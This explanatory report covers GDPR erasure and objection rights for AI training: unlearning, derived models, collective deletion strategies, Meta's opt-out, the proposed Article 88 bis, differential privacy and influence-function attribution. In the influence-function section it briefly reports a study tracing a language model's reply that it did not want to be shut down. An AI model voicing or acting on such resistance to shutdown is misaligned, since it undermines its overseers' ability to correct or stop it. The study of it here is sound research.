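CNIL and some legal scholars disagree about whether a person can insist on retraining. CNIL balances the risk to the person, which depends on how sensitive the data are and what their disclosure would do, against the developer's freedom to run a business, which includes the cost of retraining. It gives two examples:

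- A language model trained on many public sources correctly tells users about the roles of public figures, and one of them asks to be erased. The developer may in principle refuse, because retraining is very expensive.
- An insurance model trained on real cases reveals how much a particular person received for a claim. The company must in principle find a solution, even though the person did not object when it collected the data.

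An output filter can be the solution, but only if the developer shows that users cannot get around it. CNIL prefers that the filter detect and mask personal data in every answer, rather than work from a list of people who have complained, because such a list changes the model's outputs in ways that may help an attacker identify the people on it.

Juliussen and colleagues, whom Grasshoff and colleagues quote, read Article 17 more strictly. They argue that full retraining is the only unlearning method with a proven guarantee, and that people can therefore demand it. The text partly supports them, because the duty to erase makes no allowance for technology, cost or effort, while two related duties do. Article 17 requires a controller to consider technology and cost when it tells other organisations about a request to erase data it has made public, and Article 19 excuses it from notifying recipients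 if that would take disproportionate effort.

CNIL says the right to erasure is not absolute and essentially follows from the right to object, which already involves weighing the person's interests against the controller's. This reasoning works for someone who objects to an otherwise lawful use of their data, but it is less convincing when a developer has used someone's health records unlawfully. Unlawful processing is a separate ground for erasure, and Article 17 does not make that ground depend on the cost of complying.

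However, the strict reading would often achieve very little, because removing one person's data barely changes a model that did not memorise it. Someone in the insurance customer's position has much more to gain.

These two people are hard to tell apart, and the developer has most of the evidence. It may also be able to rely on Article 11 and reply that it cannot identify anyone in the model. Grasshoff and colleagues note that the article might even discourage a controller from looking, since the controller need not process extra information merely to identify someone, and attacking its own model could expose other people.

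A developer's choices also affect how difficult deletion is. If it trains on a single undivided dataset and then discards the data, it can no longer retrain the model without one person's data. CNIL does not require controllers that cannot identify people to keep training data just to answer requests, which is reasonable because keeping the data creates privacy risks of its own. But this lets a developer refuse a request because of a problem it created. CNIL partly addresses this by treating refusals as valid only in the current state of technology, so developers may later have to accept requests that they can refuse today. It also urges them to anonymise training data or, failing that, to make sure that the trained model is anonymous.

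### Copies and derived models

Even a perfect deletion changes only one copy of a model. Developers distribute models to other companies, which fine-tune them on their own data, combine them with other models and pass them on. Grasshoff and colleagues call the resulting models "models in the dark", because the people affected, and often the original developer, do not know they exist. Companies in such a chain typically know only their immediate suppliers and customers.

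Suppose a developer releases a model, three companies adapt it, and three more adapt each of those versions, continuing for four rounds of adaptation in all. This produces 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 derived models, of which the developer knows about three. Any of them may have inherited a memorised phone number, and retraining the original model doesn't change them.

A person who starts at the far end of the chain, with the company behind the chatbot they used, does no better. That company may be able to change its own version of the model, but it probably never had the original training data, so it cannot retrain, and the model it started from remains in use elsewhere. To be deleted everywhere, the person would have to find and write to all 121 controllers.

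The GDPR requires a controller to tell the recipients of personal data about an erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. CNIL suggests that developers require their customers by contract to use only regularly updated versions of a model, and encourage them to delete old ones. This can work for a company with a customer list, but such terms are much harder to enforce once a developer has published the weights for anyone to download.

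Models that keep learning from new data raise a related problem within a single company. Each version is built from the one before, so a record used to train the first version also influences all later ones. To delete it exactly, the developer would have to repeat every later stage of training.

### When many people ask at once

Researchers often test unlearning by deleting records at random, but real people have reasons for asking to be deleted, and they may know what others are doing. Cianfarani and Cohen studied how these differences change the effect of deletion on a model.

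Deletion requests are *adaptive* if people can respond to earlier deletions, and *non-adaptive* if they must all decide at the start. Cianfarani and Cohen imagine Alice, who uses an online model and sees no reason to request deletion. Weeks later, after the developer has deleted other people, the model starts to repeat her personal data, and she can still ask to be removed. Bob is in a worse position because he can test a company's model and request deletion only before the company publishes the weights. The model does not reveal his data during testing, so he makes no request. The company then deletes everyone who did and publishes a model that reveals Bob's data, when it is too late for him to act. The vulnerability that Carlini and colleagues observed after deletions suggests that this could happen in practice.

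A deletion request is *individual* if the person decides using only their own data and the model's behaviour, and *collective* if they can also use knowledge of the whole training dataset. For example, participants in an anonymous medical study make individual requests because they cannot contact one another, while romance novelists whose guild votes on whether all of them should leave the dataset make collective ones.

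To measure the difference, Cianfarani and Cohen assumed the worst case, in which people choose their deletions to make the model as inaccurate as possible. They began with a simple model of learning in which the population consists of groups and everyone in a group has the same correct label. The trained model stores the label of every group it has seen and picks at random between two labels for any other, so it is right half the time for those groups. The developer retrains exactly after each deletion request.

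In this setting, deleting one person's data usually doesn't change the model's predictions. If a group has 48 members in the data and 47 leave, the model can still predict the group's label from the one who remains. Once that person leaves too, its prediction is a guess. People who want to affect the model therefore have to remove whole groups with a limited number of deletions. Choosing which groups to remove is a version of the *knapsack problem*, the problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit into a bag.

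Suppose a population is split evenly into two groups, and the number of deletions allowed equals the average number of people from each group in the dataset. Each group has about a 50% chance of being smaller than average, in which case all of its members can be deleted. Deleting a whole group raises the model's error rate by 25 percentage points, because the model then guesses wrongly half the time about half the population.

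- People acting collectively know which group is smaller and remove that one. They fail only if both groups are larger than average, which happens a quarter of the time. The expected rise in error is 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16.
- People acting individually do not know the sizes, so they have to guess which group to remove. It is small enough half the time, and the expected rise is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8.

The ratio is 1.5, so knowing the dataset makes the same number of deletions 50% more damaging. Cianfarani and Cohen call this ratio a gap and calculate it for four comparisons.

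| Comparison of the best possible strategies | Gap |
|---|---|
| Collective against individual, non-adaptive | at least 1.5 |
| Collective against individual, adaptive | at least 1.5 |
| Adaptive against non-adaptive, individual | at least about 1.06 |
| Adaptive against non-adaptive, collective | exactly 1 |

Individuals gain something by adapting, because they learn from each completed deletion how large a group was and how many requests they have left. The 1.06 figure comes from a computer search over cases with three groups, so the gap may be larger in other cases. A collective that knows the whole dataset gains nothing by adapting, because it can work out in advance what every retrained model would do.

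Cianfarani and Cohen then trained an image classifier, ResNet18, on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They deleted 9,000 pictures, 36% of the total, in batches of 1,000, retrained after each batch, and averaged the results over four trials. They used different strategies to choose the order of deletion.

With random deletions, the model's accuracy on new pictures ended at 83.2%. The researchers also tested a collective strategy that deleted the most valuable pictures first, ranked by data Shapley, an estimate of how much each picture contributes to the model's accuracy. Accuracy fell to 81.6% when they fixed the ranking at the start, and to 62.7% when they recalculated it as the deletions went on.

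The large effect of adapting is consistent with the theoretical gap of exactly 1 for collectives, because the theory compares the best possible strategies and the Shapley ranking is only a rule of thumb. A collective with full knowledge and enough computing power could have planned the whole sequence of deletions in advance and done at least as much damage.

Two other strategies are closer to what worried individuals might do. In one, the people whose pictures the model classifies most confidently leave first, and in the other, those whose presence in the training data is easiest to detect. Both did about as much damage as random deletion, and adapting made almost no difference. An individual version of the Shapley strategy, which estimated each picture's value from a different sample of the data, did less damage than random deletion, probably because the estimates were unreliable.

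The results also depended on the unlearning method. Relabelling gave broadly the same pattern as retraining, but with SCRUB even the adaptive collective strategy had a much smaller effect. SCRUB is therefore attractive to a developer that wants to protect its model from coordinated requests, but less reassuring for the people who leave, because an exactly unlearned model would have lost what they contributed.

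Cianfarani and Cohen present the work as a proof of concept, which uses one dataset, one type of model and approximate Shapley values. Few real groups could carry out the strongest strategy, which requires access to all the training data, a third or more of the contributors, and a developer that retrains repeatedly and publishes each result. The strategy also aims to damage the model, whereas most people who ask for erasure want privacy. Such deliberate withdrawal is a form of data strike. A developer might be able to counter it by collecting similar data from other people and continuing to train, which would restore the model's accuracy without using anything from those who left.

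## Objecting to the use of one's data for AI training: Meta's opt-out and the EU's proposed Article 88 bis

Keeping someone's data out of a model before training is much easier than deleting it afterwards, because the developer only has to leave it out of the dataset. People can use the right to object, in Article 21 of the GDPR, to keep their data out if they hear about the training in time. In spring 2025, Meta gave Facebook and Instagram users in the EU about six weeks to object before it trained its AI on their public posts.

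### Meta's objection form

Meta had planned to start training in June 2024, but paused after the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator under the GDPR, asked it to wait. On 14 April 2025 it announced that it would try again, and it began training on 27 May. Meta relied on its "legitimate interests", one of the legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR, so it did not ask for consent. It planned to use adults' public posts and comments, and what people typed to its assistant, Meta AI. It said it would leave out private messages between friends and relatives, and the accounts of users under 18.

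Meta told users about the plan in its apps and by email, with a link to an objection form. Users did not have to give a reason, and Meta promised to honour every objection, including those it had received in 2024. Article 21 guarantees less, because people must give grounds relating to their particular situation and a company can weigh each objection.

Users could still object after 27 May, but Meta then excluded their posts only from future training. Models that had already learned from the posts stayed the same, and removing the posts' influence would have required the same unlearning methods as an erasure request.

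An objection covered only what the person had published. Meta warned on its help pages that it might still use a photograph of an objector, or a caption that mentioned them, if another user had shared it. Suppose a woman has 200 public posts and her friends mention her in 50 of theirs. Her objection removes her 200 posts, but each of the other 50 stays unless the friend who posted it also objects, and some of them may reveal more about her than anything she wrote.

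The form was still available in autumn 2026. Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, describes two Instagram users who objected through the app's privacy centre and received emailed confirmation that Meta had approved the objection. By then Meta was asking people to explain why they objected. When Cole tried the form from an American account through a London connection, Cole got an error message that it was only for people in certain regions.

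### The Cologne ruling and the Irish regulator

A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on users' posts. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before the training started. It accepted that developing AI was a legitimate purpose and that no less intrusive method would work as well, because nobody can reliably anonymise so much data. It then weighed Meta's interest against the users'. The posts would include sensitive details and information about children and other third parties, but Meta would use only posts that search engines could already find, and users could object or make their posts private.

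The court thus counted the opt-out in Meta's favour. An opt-out that few people use can help make it lawful to train on everyone else's posts, including those of people who never saw the notice.

The court held that the GDPR's ban on using sensitive data about third parties took effect only once the person concerned asked for the data to be removed. Someone whose friend has written about her illness would therefore have to know about the post before the ban could protect her. The ruling was on an application for an interim order, so it did not settle the question. In August 2025 a court in Schleswig-Holstein rejected a similar application from a Dutch foundation, saying the foundation had waited too long for the matter to be urgent. Hamburg's data protection authority had opened its own urgent procedure against Meta but dropped it in favour of a common European approach.

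The Irish regulator did not prohibit the training either. In May 2025 it listed changes Meta had made at its request, including clearer notices, a longer notice period and a simpler form, and it told Meta to report on how well the safeguards worked. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this approach, in which companies take part voluntarily and the regulator tries to influence a product's design before the company processes anyone's data. The report covers the regulator's supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025 and has separate chapters on the right to object, transparency and legal basis. Changes made this way reach every user at once, without anyone having to complain. But users take no part in the negotiations, which produce no judgment they could rely on later.

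This approach has also led several companies to promise not to train models on private messages collected through AI agents that users connect to their email or messaging accounts. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), issued on 4 December, the companies had planned to do so until the regulator told them it would breach the GDPR. No opt-out could have achieved this, because people who write to someone with such an agent probably don't know it exists and so could not have objected.

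### The draft guidelines on web scraping

Other companies may also copy public posts with automated tools. The European Data Protection Board adopted its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* on 7 July 2026 as a draft for public consultation. The guidelines cover private organisations that scrape websites to train generative AI or that reuse a dataset someone else has scraped. They do not cover an organisation's use of its own data, so they would apply to a rival that scraped Facebook but not to Meta's training on its own users' posts.

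The Board accepts that scraping can have legitimate interests as its legal basis under the three conditions the Cologne court examined. The company must have a legitimate interest and need the data to pursue it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh that interest. The company can strengthen its case on the third condition with safeguards such as excluding certain sources, collecting only freely accessible data, deleting or anonymising personal data early, and making it easier for people to exercise their rights.

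The right to object is weakest when a company scrapes its training data from the web. Meta could write to its users, but a company that scrapes millions of pages usually has no contact details for the people on them. Under the draft, the company may not have to inform them individually if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and people who do not know about the scraping cannot object to it.

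The Board's other suggestions rely less on each person to object. Companies could exclude certain categories of data from collection, or skip websites that clearly oppose scraping. If companies respect its refusal, a forum that opposes scraping protects all its members, including those who have never heard of Article 21.

### Article 88 bis

The European Commission wants the GDPR to state the legal basis for AI training. Article 88c, which it proposed in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus package, would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI.

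In February, the Council of the EU's *Presidency discussion note* (2026) recorded that several member states had reservations about the AI provisions or wanted to discuss them further. A compromise text of 15 April opposed adding the article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Ireland took over the Council's presidency in July, and its draft, which leaked in September, put the clause back, according to The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the position that the member states agreed in October, which contains the clause as Article 88 bis.

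Cornelißen explains that under this text, a company could process personal data to develop or run an AI system on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. It would still have to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned, as that legal basis requires. Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 would apply to such processing whatever its legal basis.

The Council's rule for sensitive data, such as data about health, is narrower. Companies could not deliberately collect such data for training, and a company that found any included incidentally would have to delete them. If deletion was technically impossible, it would have to keep the data out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes the Commission's version of this exception as covering sensitive data "you never wanted but cannot fully avoid". The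 Council's rule would let a company filter a trained model's outputs when it could not delete the data, but users can get around such filters by rewording a question.

The main differences from the Commission's proposal concern the safeguards.

| | Commission's Article 88c, November 2025 | Council's Article 88 bis, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Legitimate interests, weighed against people's rights | The same |
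| Right to object | Unconditional | As in Article 21, which has conditions |
| Other safeguards | Names data minimisation and more transparency | General duty to have safeguards |
| Sensitive data that remain in training data | Remove them, or shield them if removal takes disproportionate effort | Remove them, or shield them if removal is technically impossible |

The change to the right to object matters most for individuals. The Commission's version would let a person refuse without giving a reason. Under Article 21, a company could ask what is special about the person's situation and reject an objection based only on dislike of the idea, and Meta's 2025 promise to honour every objection would remain voluntary.

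In September the Irish draft offered even less. ETUCE, the European federation of teachers' unions, complained in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that the draft had dropped the Commission's safeguards on data minimisation, transparency and objection, and the exclusion for children. Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) reports that the reference to Article 21 was added later, after some governments pressed for it.

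Another part of the Council's position, a new Article 25a, would treat pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, as not personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind the codes. If such a recipient bought a dataset for training, those people would have no right to object to its use of their data, although they could still object to the seller's.

### The dispute over the Council's text

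The Council says it wants to reduce costs and uncertainty for companies. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, quotes the Irish minister Thomas Byrne as saying the package would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation" while maintaining existing policy goals. Companies already train on the basis of legitimate interests, and an explicit rule would spare them defending that choice before each regulator and court. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, had criticised the member states' draft in June on similar grounds, arguing that it left too much to regulators whose strict readings of the GDPR had made reform necessary.

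noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation". The organisation, which also brought Holmen's complaint, argues that almost any use of personal data would become lawful if it happened in the context of AI. That would include data people entered on social media decades ago, and data about people who have never been customers of an AI company. It expects the largest American companies to gain most, because they hold the most data. It also says that the reference to Article 21 adds nothing, since the article applies anyway.

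noyb is nearly right about Article 21. On Cornelißen's reading, the reference would extend the right to AI processing on other legal bases, such as a contract, which Article 21 does not cover today. But Meta and most companies that scrape the web rely on legitimate interests, where people can already object. noyb's claim that AI processing would be lawful automatically goes further than Cornelißen's account, in which the weighing of interests remains. ETUCE makes a more cautious version of the point, which is that a law naming AI as a legitimate interest would create a presumption in its favour and tilt the balance. That seems likely, although Meta won in Cologne without any such law.

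Some governments have other objections. According to Ströbele Romero, Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia argued that the GDPR should stay technology-neutral, and Spain wanted to keep requiring companies to justify any use of real data.

Article 88 bis is still a proposal. Negotiations can start only once the European Parliament has agreed on its position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February 2027. Parliament's two lead negotiators are working through more than 1,500 amendments and disagree about the aim. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, rules out compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party wants real deregulation.

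### How little one person's data can change

An objector gets a model trained without their posts. What they gain depends on the leave-one-out effect, which for most people and most answers is tiny. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, turns that smallness into a guarantee. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every possible set of results S and every two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data,

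Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

M might be a way of training a model, and S might be all the models that complete a certain phone number correctly. The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less one person's data can change the probability of a result. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so a result with a probability of 5% without a person's data has a probability of at most about 5.5% with it. The formula also holds with the datasets swapped, so the probability can't fall below about 4.5%.

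Developers achieve this by adding random noise. Suppose the statistician is again averaging 1,000 incomes, and counts any income above 200,000 as 200,000. Replacing one person's income with another's can then move the average by at most 200. To get ε = 0.1, the statistician divides 200 by 0.1 and adds noise with a typical size of 2,000. The published figure might be 28,500 or 31,200 instead of 30,000, and nobody can detect the shift of about 100 that the high earner causes. With a million people, the typical noise would be only 2, so statistics from large datasets can be both private and accurate.

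The differential privacy guarantee that protects people who take part in a study also limits what they can gain by staying out. Dwork and Aaron Roth's *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014) gives the example of a medical study which finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer that knows a certain woman smokes then raises her premium. The study has harmed her, but it would have reached the same conclusion if she had refused to take part.

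Suppose that a study of smoking and cancer had a 90% chance of raising a smoker's insurance premium with her data in it, and that the researchers used differential privacy with ε = 0.1. Her chance of avoiding the increase was 10% with her data included and could have been at most 11.05% without it, so removing her data would still have left at least an 88.9% chance of the increase. Her premium rises because the study finds a link between smoking and cancer in other people and the insurer knows she smokes. Someone who objects to Meta's training is in the same position if a model learns from other people's posts how to guess a person's health or politics, a problem that some philosophers discuss as predictive privacy.

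### A language model trained with differential privacy

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights trained with differential privacy from the start. At each step, the training program works out how every passage in a batch would change the weights and caps the size of each change, so no single passage can shift the weights far. It then adds the changes together and mixes in noise before updating the model.

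VaultGemma's guarantee has an ε of 2 and a δ of about 1 in 10 billion. The formula adds δ to its right-hand side, which allows a tiny extra probability beyond the limit. Since e² is about 7.4, a result that has a 5% probability when a passage is left out of the training data could have a probability of up to 37% when it is included. This worst-case limit is far looser than the one in the smoking example. In practice, Google found no detectable memorisation when it gave the model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of passages from the training data.

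The guarantee covers passages of 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 English words), not people. If information about someone appears in 20 passages, the limits add up and ε for that person rises to 40, which offers practically no protection. Google says the model should be essentially unable to provide a fact that appears in only one passage, but can provide one that appears in many. Meta's form has the same gap, since it removes a person's own posts but leaves those of their friends.

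Privacy protection also made VaultGemma less capable. Google judged it about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it answered about 11% of the questions correctly, while Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size, answered about 40%. The noise that protects privacy hides rare facts, including both people's phone numbers and the answers to quiz questions.

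### Reasons to object all the same

Few large models come with a guarantee like VaultGemma's, and without one a single post can matter a great deal to the person who wrote it. Suppose a woman published her phone number once, and a model completes it correctly 40% of the time if her post was in the training data and practically never otherwise. Objecting before training would change almost nothing about the model's other answers, but it would prevent the model from completing her number, before anyone could extract it and without the expense of retraining.

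People can also have reasons to refuse that have nothing to do with the model's answers. A father who wrote publicly about his child's death may not want a company to use the text to build a product, even if users would never notice the difference. If one person's posts barely affect the model, the company loses very little by leaving them out, so it can hardly claim compelling grounds under Article 21 to keep them. Its best reply is that many people might object at once.

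Even if that reply is right, objections add up. Under differential privacy, one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. For a group of *k* people, the limit is e^(*k*ε). At ε = 0.1, a probability of 5% can rise to at most 13.6% if ten people add their data. For 30 people the limit exceeds 100%, so the guarantee no longer restricts how far that probability can rise. A large enough group can therefore change what a model learns, which is also why researchers can learn from a differentially private study.

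The direction of the change depends on who objects. If 50 of the 1,000 people in the income example earned 130,000 and all of them withdrew, the exact average would fall from 30,000 to about 24,700. If only one of them withdrew, it would fall by about 100. A lender could still use the new average to set credit limits for all 50, though it would describe them less accurately than the old one.

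## Tracing an output back to individuals with influence functions

A large group of people can change what a model learns by withdrawing their data, but an individual usually wants to know whether data from or about them contributed to a particular output. An author may ask whether a chatbot's story draws on their novels, and Arve Hjalmar Holmen could ask whether any text about him led ChatGPT to falsely call him a murderer. Researchers try to answer such questions with *training data attribution*, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a given model behaviour.

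A reliable method would help people exercise several rights. A company could credit or pay the people whose work shaped an answer. Someone who asks for deletion could find out whether it would change anything, and a refused loan applicant could learn that a few faulty records about past borrowers had lowered her score. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) also considers chatbot users, who want to check sources and avoid accidental plagiarism.

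These aims need different degrees of precision. Wührl and colleagues point out that a blanket licence may be able to pay creators without detailed tracing, whereas a writer who wants a reputation as an expert needs readers to see their name next to the idea. Citing sources is fairly easy when a chatbot searches the web, because the system has a list of the pages it added to the prompt. There is no such list for what a model learned in training, so researchers have to estimate which sources contributed to an output.

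### Deriving the influence function

The quantity to estimate is the leave-one-out effect of a single training example. Influence functions come from the statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to modern machine learning. The derivation uses these symbols:

- *n* is the number of training examples, and *z* is the one to remove.
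- θ stands for the model's weights, and θ̂ for their values after training.
- L(*z*, θ) is the *loss*, a number that is high when a model with weights θ does badly on example *z*.
- R(θ) is the average loss over all *n* examples. Training looks for the weights that make it as small as possible.

It then takes four steps.

1. **Reweight the example slightly.** Instead of deleting *z*, add a small amount ε to its weight, so that training minimises R(θ) + ε L(*z*, θ). Each example has a weight of 1/*n* in the average, so deleting *z* means setting ε to −1/*n*.
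2. **Take the gradient.** The *gradient*, written ∇, is a list with one slope for each weight, which gives how fast the loss rises when that weight increases a little. At the lowest point of the average loss every slope is zero, so ∇R(θ̂) = 0. At the new lowest point, after the reweighting, the slopes of R(θ) + ε L(*z*, θ) are zero instead.
3. **Use the Hessian.** The *Hessian*, H, is a table of how each slope changes when each weight changes, in other words the curvature of the average loss. If the weights move by a small amount Δ, the slopes of R go from zero to about HΔ. The condition from step 2 then becomes HΔ + ε∇L(*z*, θ̂) ≈ 0.
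4. **Solve for the change.** The *inverse Hessian*, H⁻¹, undoes multiplication by H, so Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇L(*z*, θ̂). With ε = −1/*n*, the effect of deleting *z* is

Δ ≈ (1/*n*) H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*, θ̂).

The formula can be checked on the average of 1,000 incomes, which is a model with one weight. The average minimises the loss ½(θ − *x*)², whose slope is θ − *x* and whose curvature is 1. If the average is 30,000, the slope for a person who earned 130,000 is 30,000 − 130,000 = −100,000. The formula gives −100,000 / 1,000 = −100 for the change in the average when this person is removed. The true change is −100.1, and the formula is slightly off because it divides by 1,000 although only 999 people remain.

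To get from the weights to a particular output *q*, the formula multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient for that output:

change in loss on *q* ≈ (1/*n*) ∇L(*q*, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*, θ̂).

A positive result means that the model would be worse at producing *q* without the example, so the example helped.

The inverse Hessian accounts for everyone else's data. Suppose a model has two weights. Many training examples constrain the first weight, so its curvature is 10. Few constrain the second, so its curvature is 0.1. An output depends equally on both weights, with a gradient of (1, 1). One contributor's example has a gradient of (2, 0) and another's has (0, 1). Comparing gradients alone gives the contributors scores of 2 and 1. Applying the inverse Hessian divides each score by the curvature of its weight, giving 2 / 10 = 0.2 and 1 / 0.1 = 10, so the ranking reverses. The second contributor's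 data were unusual and had far more effect, because few other examples constrained that weight.

### Tests on small models

Koh and Liang compared the formula with actual retraining. They trained a simple classifier with 7,840 weights on 55,000 pictures of handwritten digits, then retrained it without each of the 500 most influential pictures in turn. The predicted and actual changes in the loss on a test picture matched closely. They repeated the test with a small neural network of 2,616 weights that had not finished training, and the correlation was still 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match. This time they continued training from the existing weights instead of starting again, which avoids much of the randomness of a fresh run.

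Another of their experiments comes close to what a person contesting a decision would need. Koh and Liang used data on about 20,000 diabetic patients to train a model to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under 10, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not, so that three of the remaining four had returned. The resulting model made wrong predictions for many other children. They picked one of these children and calculated how much each training patient had influenced the prediction. The four children left in the training data each had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient.

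The model's weights had not revealed the problem, because 14 of its 127 inputs had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child. A hospital with such a result could tell the child's parents that the prediction rested on four records. But the model was simple, and the researchers had introduced the fault themselves.

### What changes in a language model

The derivation assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, which is usually false for neural networks. Developers seldom train until the loss stops falling. The loss also has directions that curve downwards and flat directions, where the curvature is zero and H has no inverse. The standard fixes make H invertible, for instance by adding a small constant to the curvature. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that these fixes also move the estimate away from the leave-one-out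 effect.

Size is a further obstacle. The Hessian of a model with 52 billion weights would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. Researchers therefore use approximations, three of which Sindlinger and colleagues compared:

- *GradSim* leaves out the curvature and scores a training example by how similar its gradient is to the output's. In the model with two weights, it would pick the wrong contributor.
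- *TrackStar* compresses the gradients into shorter lists, records which directions they commonly share, and gives those directions less weight. The record stands in for the Hessian.
- *K-FAC* approximates the Hessian itself. It treats each layer of the network separately and rebuilds the layer's part of the table from two much smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full part would have a trillion entries, and the two small tables have two million between them.

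In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC, a refined version of K-FAC, on models with up to 52 billion weights. They looked for the training passages that most influenced a model's reply that it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but were otherwise unrelated, including one about bishops in the American colonies. For the largest model, the most influential passage was a scene from a science fiction novel in which a ship's computer named Hal talks to the crew who are about to leave it.

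The result is plausible, but it does not show that the reply would have been different without the novel. Grosse and colleagues acknowledged that influence functions poorly predict the effects of actually retraining a neural network. They checked their estimates against a narrower standard, which concerns small changes near the model's current weights. They also found that influence was spread over many passages. If so, a company could not credit a typical answer to a short list of people.

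### Can the methods find the source of a fact?

Factual answers should be the easiest to trace, because a passage either states the fact or does not. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied EK-FAC to two of Cohere's language models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They asked each model 40 factual questions, ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer, and looked for the correct answer in the top 500 documents (0.01%).

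The list contained the answer to 55% of the questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. That is far better than chance, but a contributor who supplied the relevant fact could easily be missing from the list. Ruis and colleagues suggest that the rate was lower for the larger model because its questions were more obscure, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened. The 5 million documents were also only a sample, so they may not have included the best source.

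The researchers scored only a sample of the training data because ranking all of it for a single question takes about as much computation as training the model. Someone who wants to exercise a right may therefore find that their post was never scored. If the full training data were a thousand times larger than the sample, a given person's post would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a score.

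For simple mathematics, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 7.4% of the questions for the smaller model and none for the larger. They instead showed the method, such as computer code that calculates the slope of a line, and the same documents helped with many different questions. Their authors did contribute, but what they contributed was a general technique that many other people had also explained.

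A document can look relevant without having taught the model anything. Sindlinger and colleagues tested for this in November 2026 by removing known data and retraining. Their experiment had three steps:

1. Find every training sentence that contains a particular fact or grammatical pattern.
2. Train one model on all the data and another without those sentences. Keep only the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong, since the removed sentences must have made the difference.
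3. Calculate influence scores for the first model and check whether the removed sentences come out on top.

They trained GPT-2-type models, an older and much smaller design than today's chatbots, on up to 5.6 billion tokens. The grammar results depended on the pattern. With the best method, up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the right pattern for sentences like "There are few cars", compared with 30% for "The boy hurt himself".

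For facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, at most 35% of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both names when the model was trained on public-domain and openly licensed texts, and at most 26% when it was trained on Wikipedia. Most of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two names. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which scored highly partly because the researchers had adjusted the scores for gradient size, which favours very short texts.

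K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while GradSim was the weakest throughout. Keyword search, which ranks texts by the words they share with the question, beat them all on "himself" sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite earlier research in which keyword search beat TrackStar at finding passages that state a given fact.

Deleting the sentences found to support a fact did not always remove the fact from the model. The full Wikipedia model gave the correct answer for about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its training data supported. The researchers removed the sentences that mentioned both names in a fact, and for rarer names also those that mentioned only one, and then retrained the model. The retrained model got 261 of the 660 wrong but still got about 400 right. It may have inferred those 400 from related facts, or the search may have missed sentences that used other names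 for the same things. Removing one fact could also correct the answer to another question. With "Warsaw" gone as a competing answer, the model could choose "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic.

The study is limited because its models were small and each was trained only once. Still, its conditions favoured the methods, because the removed sentences had already been confirmed to matter. In a real dispute, nobody would know that in advance.

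### Do the scores predict what happens after a change?

The tests above check whether high-scoring examples look right. A person who wants erasure needs to know what will happen if the company acts on the scores, and several 2026 studies found a weak link between the scores and the effects of acting on them.

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how four open language models learned to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They used influence functions to select the 2.5% of training examples predicted to matter most, then retrained the models with those examples deleted or given double weight. The effects were unstable and sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. Keeping the questions in those examples but rewriting the answers changed the models' behaviour strongly and in the intended direction. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had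 a much smaller effect.

The scores had therefore identified examples that could make a difference if rewritten, but not if deleted. In legal terms, rectifying the selected examples worked better than erasing them. The comparison is limited, because the researchers rewrote thousands of examples to teach a behaviour, whereas a person who asks for rectification wants one statement corrected.

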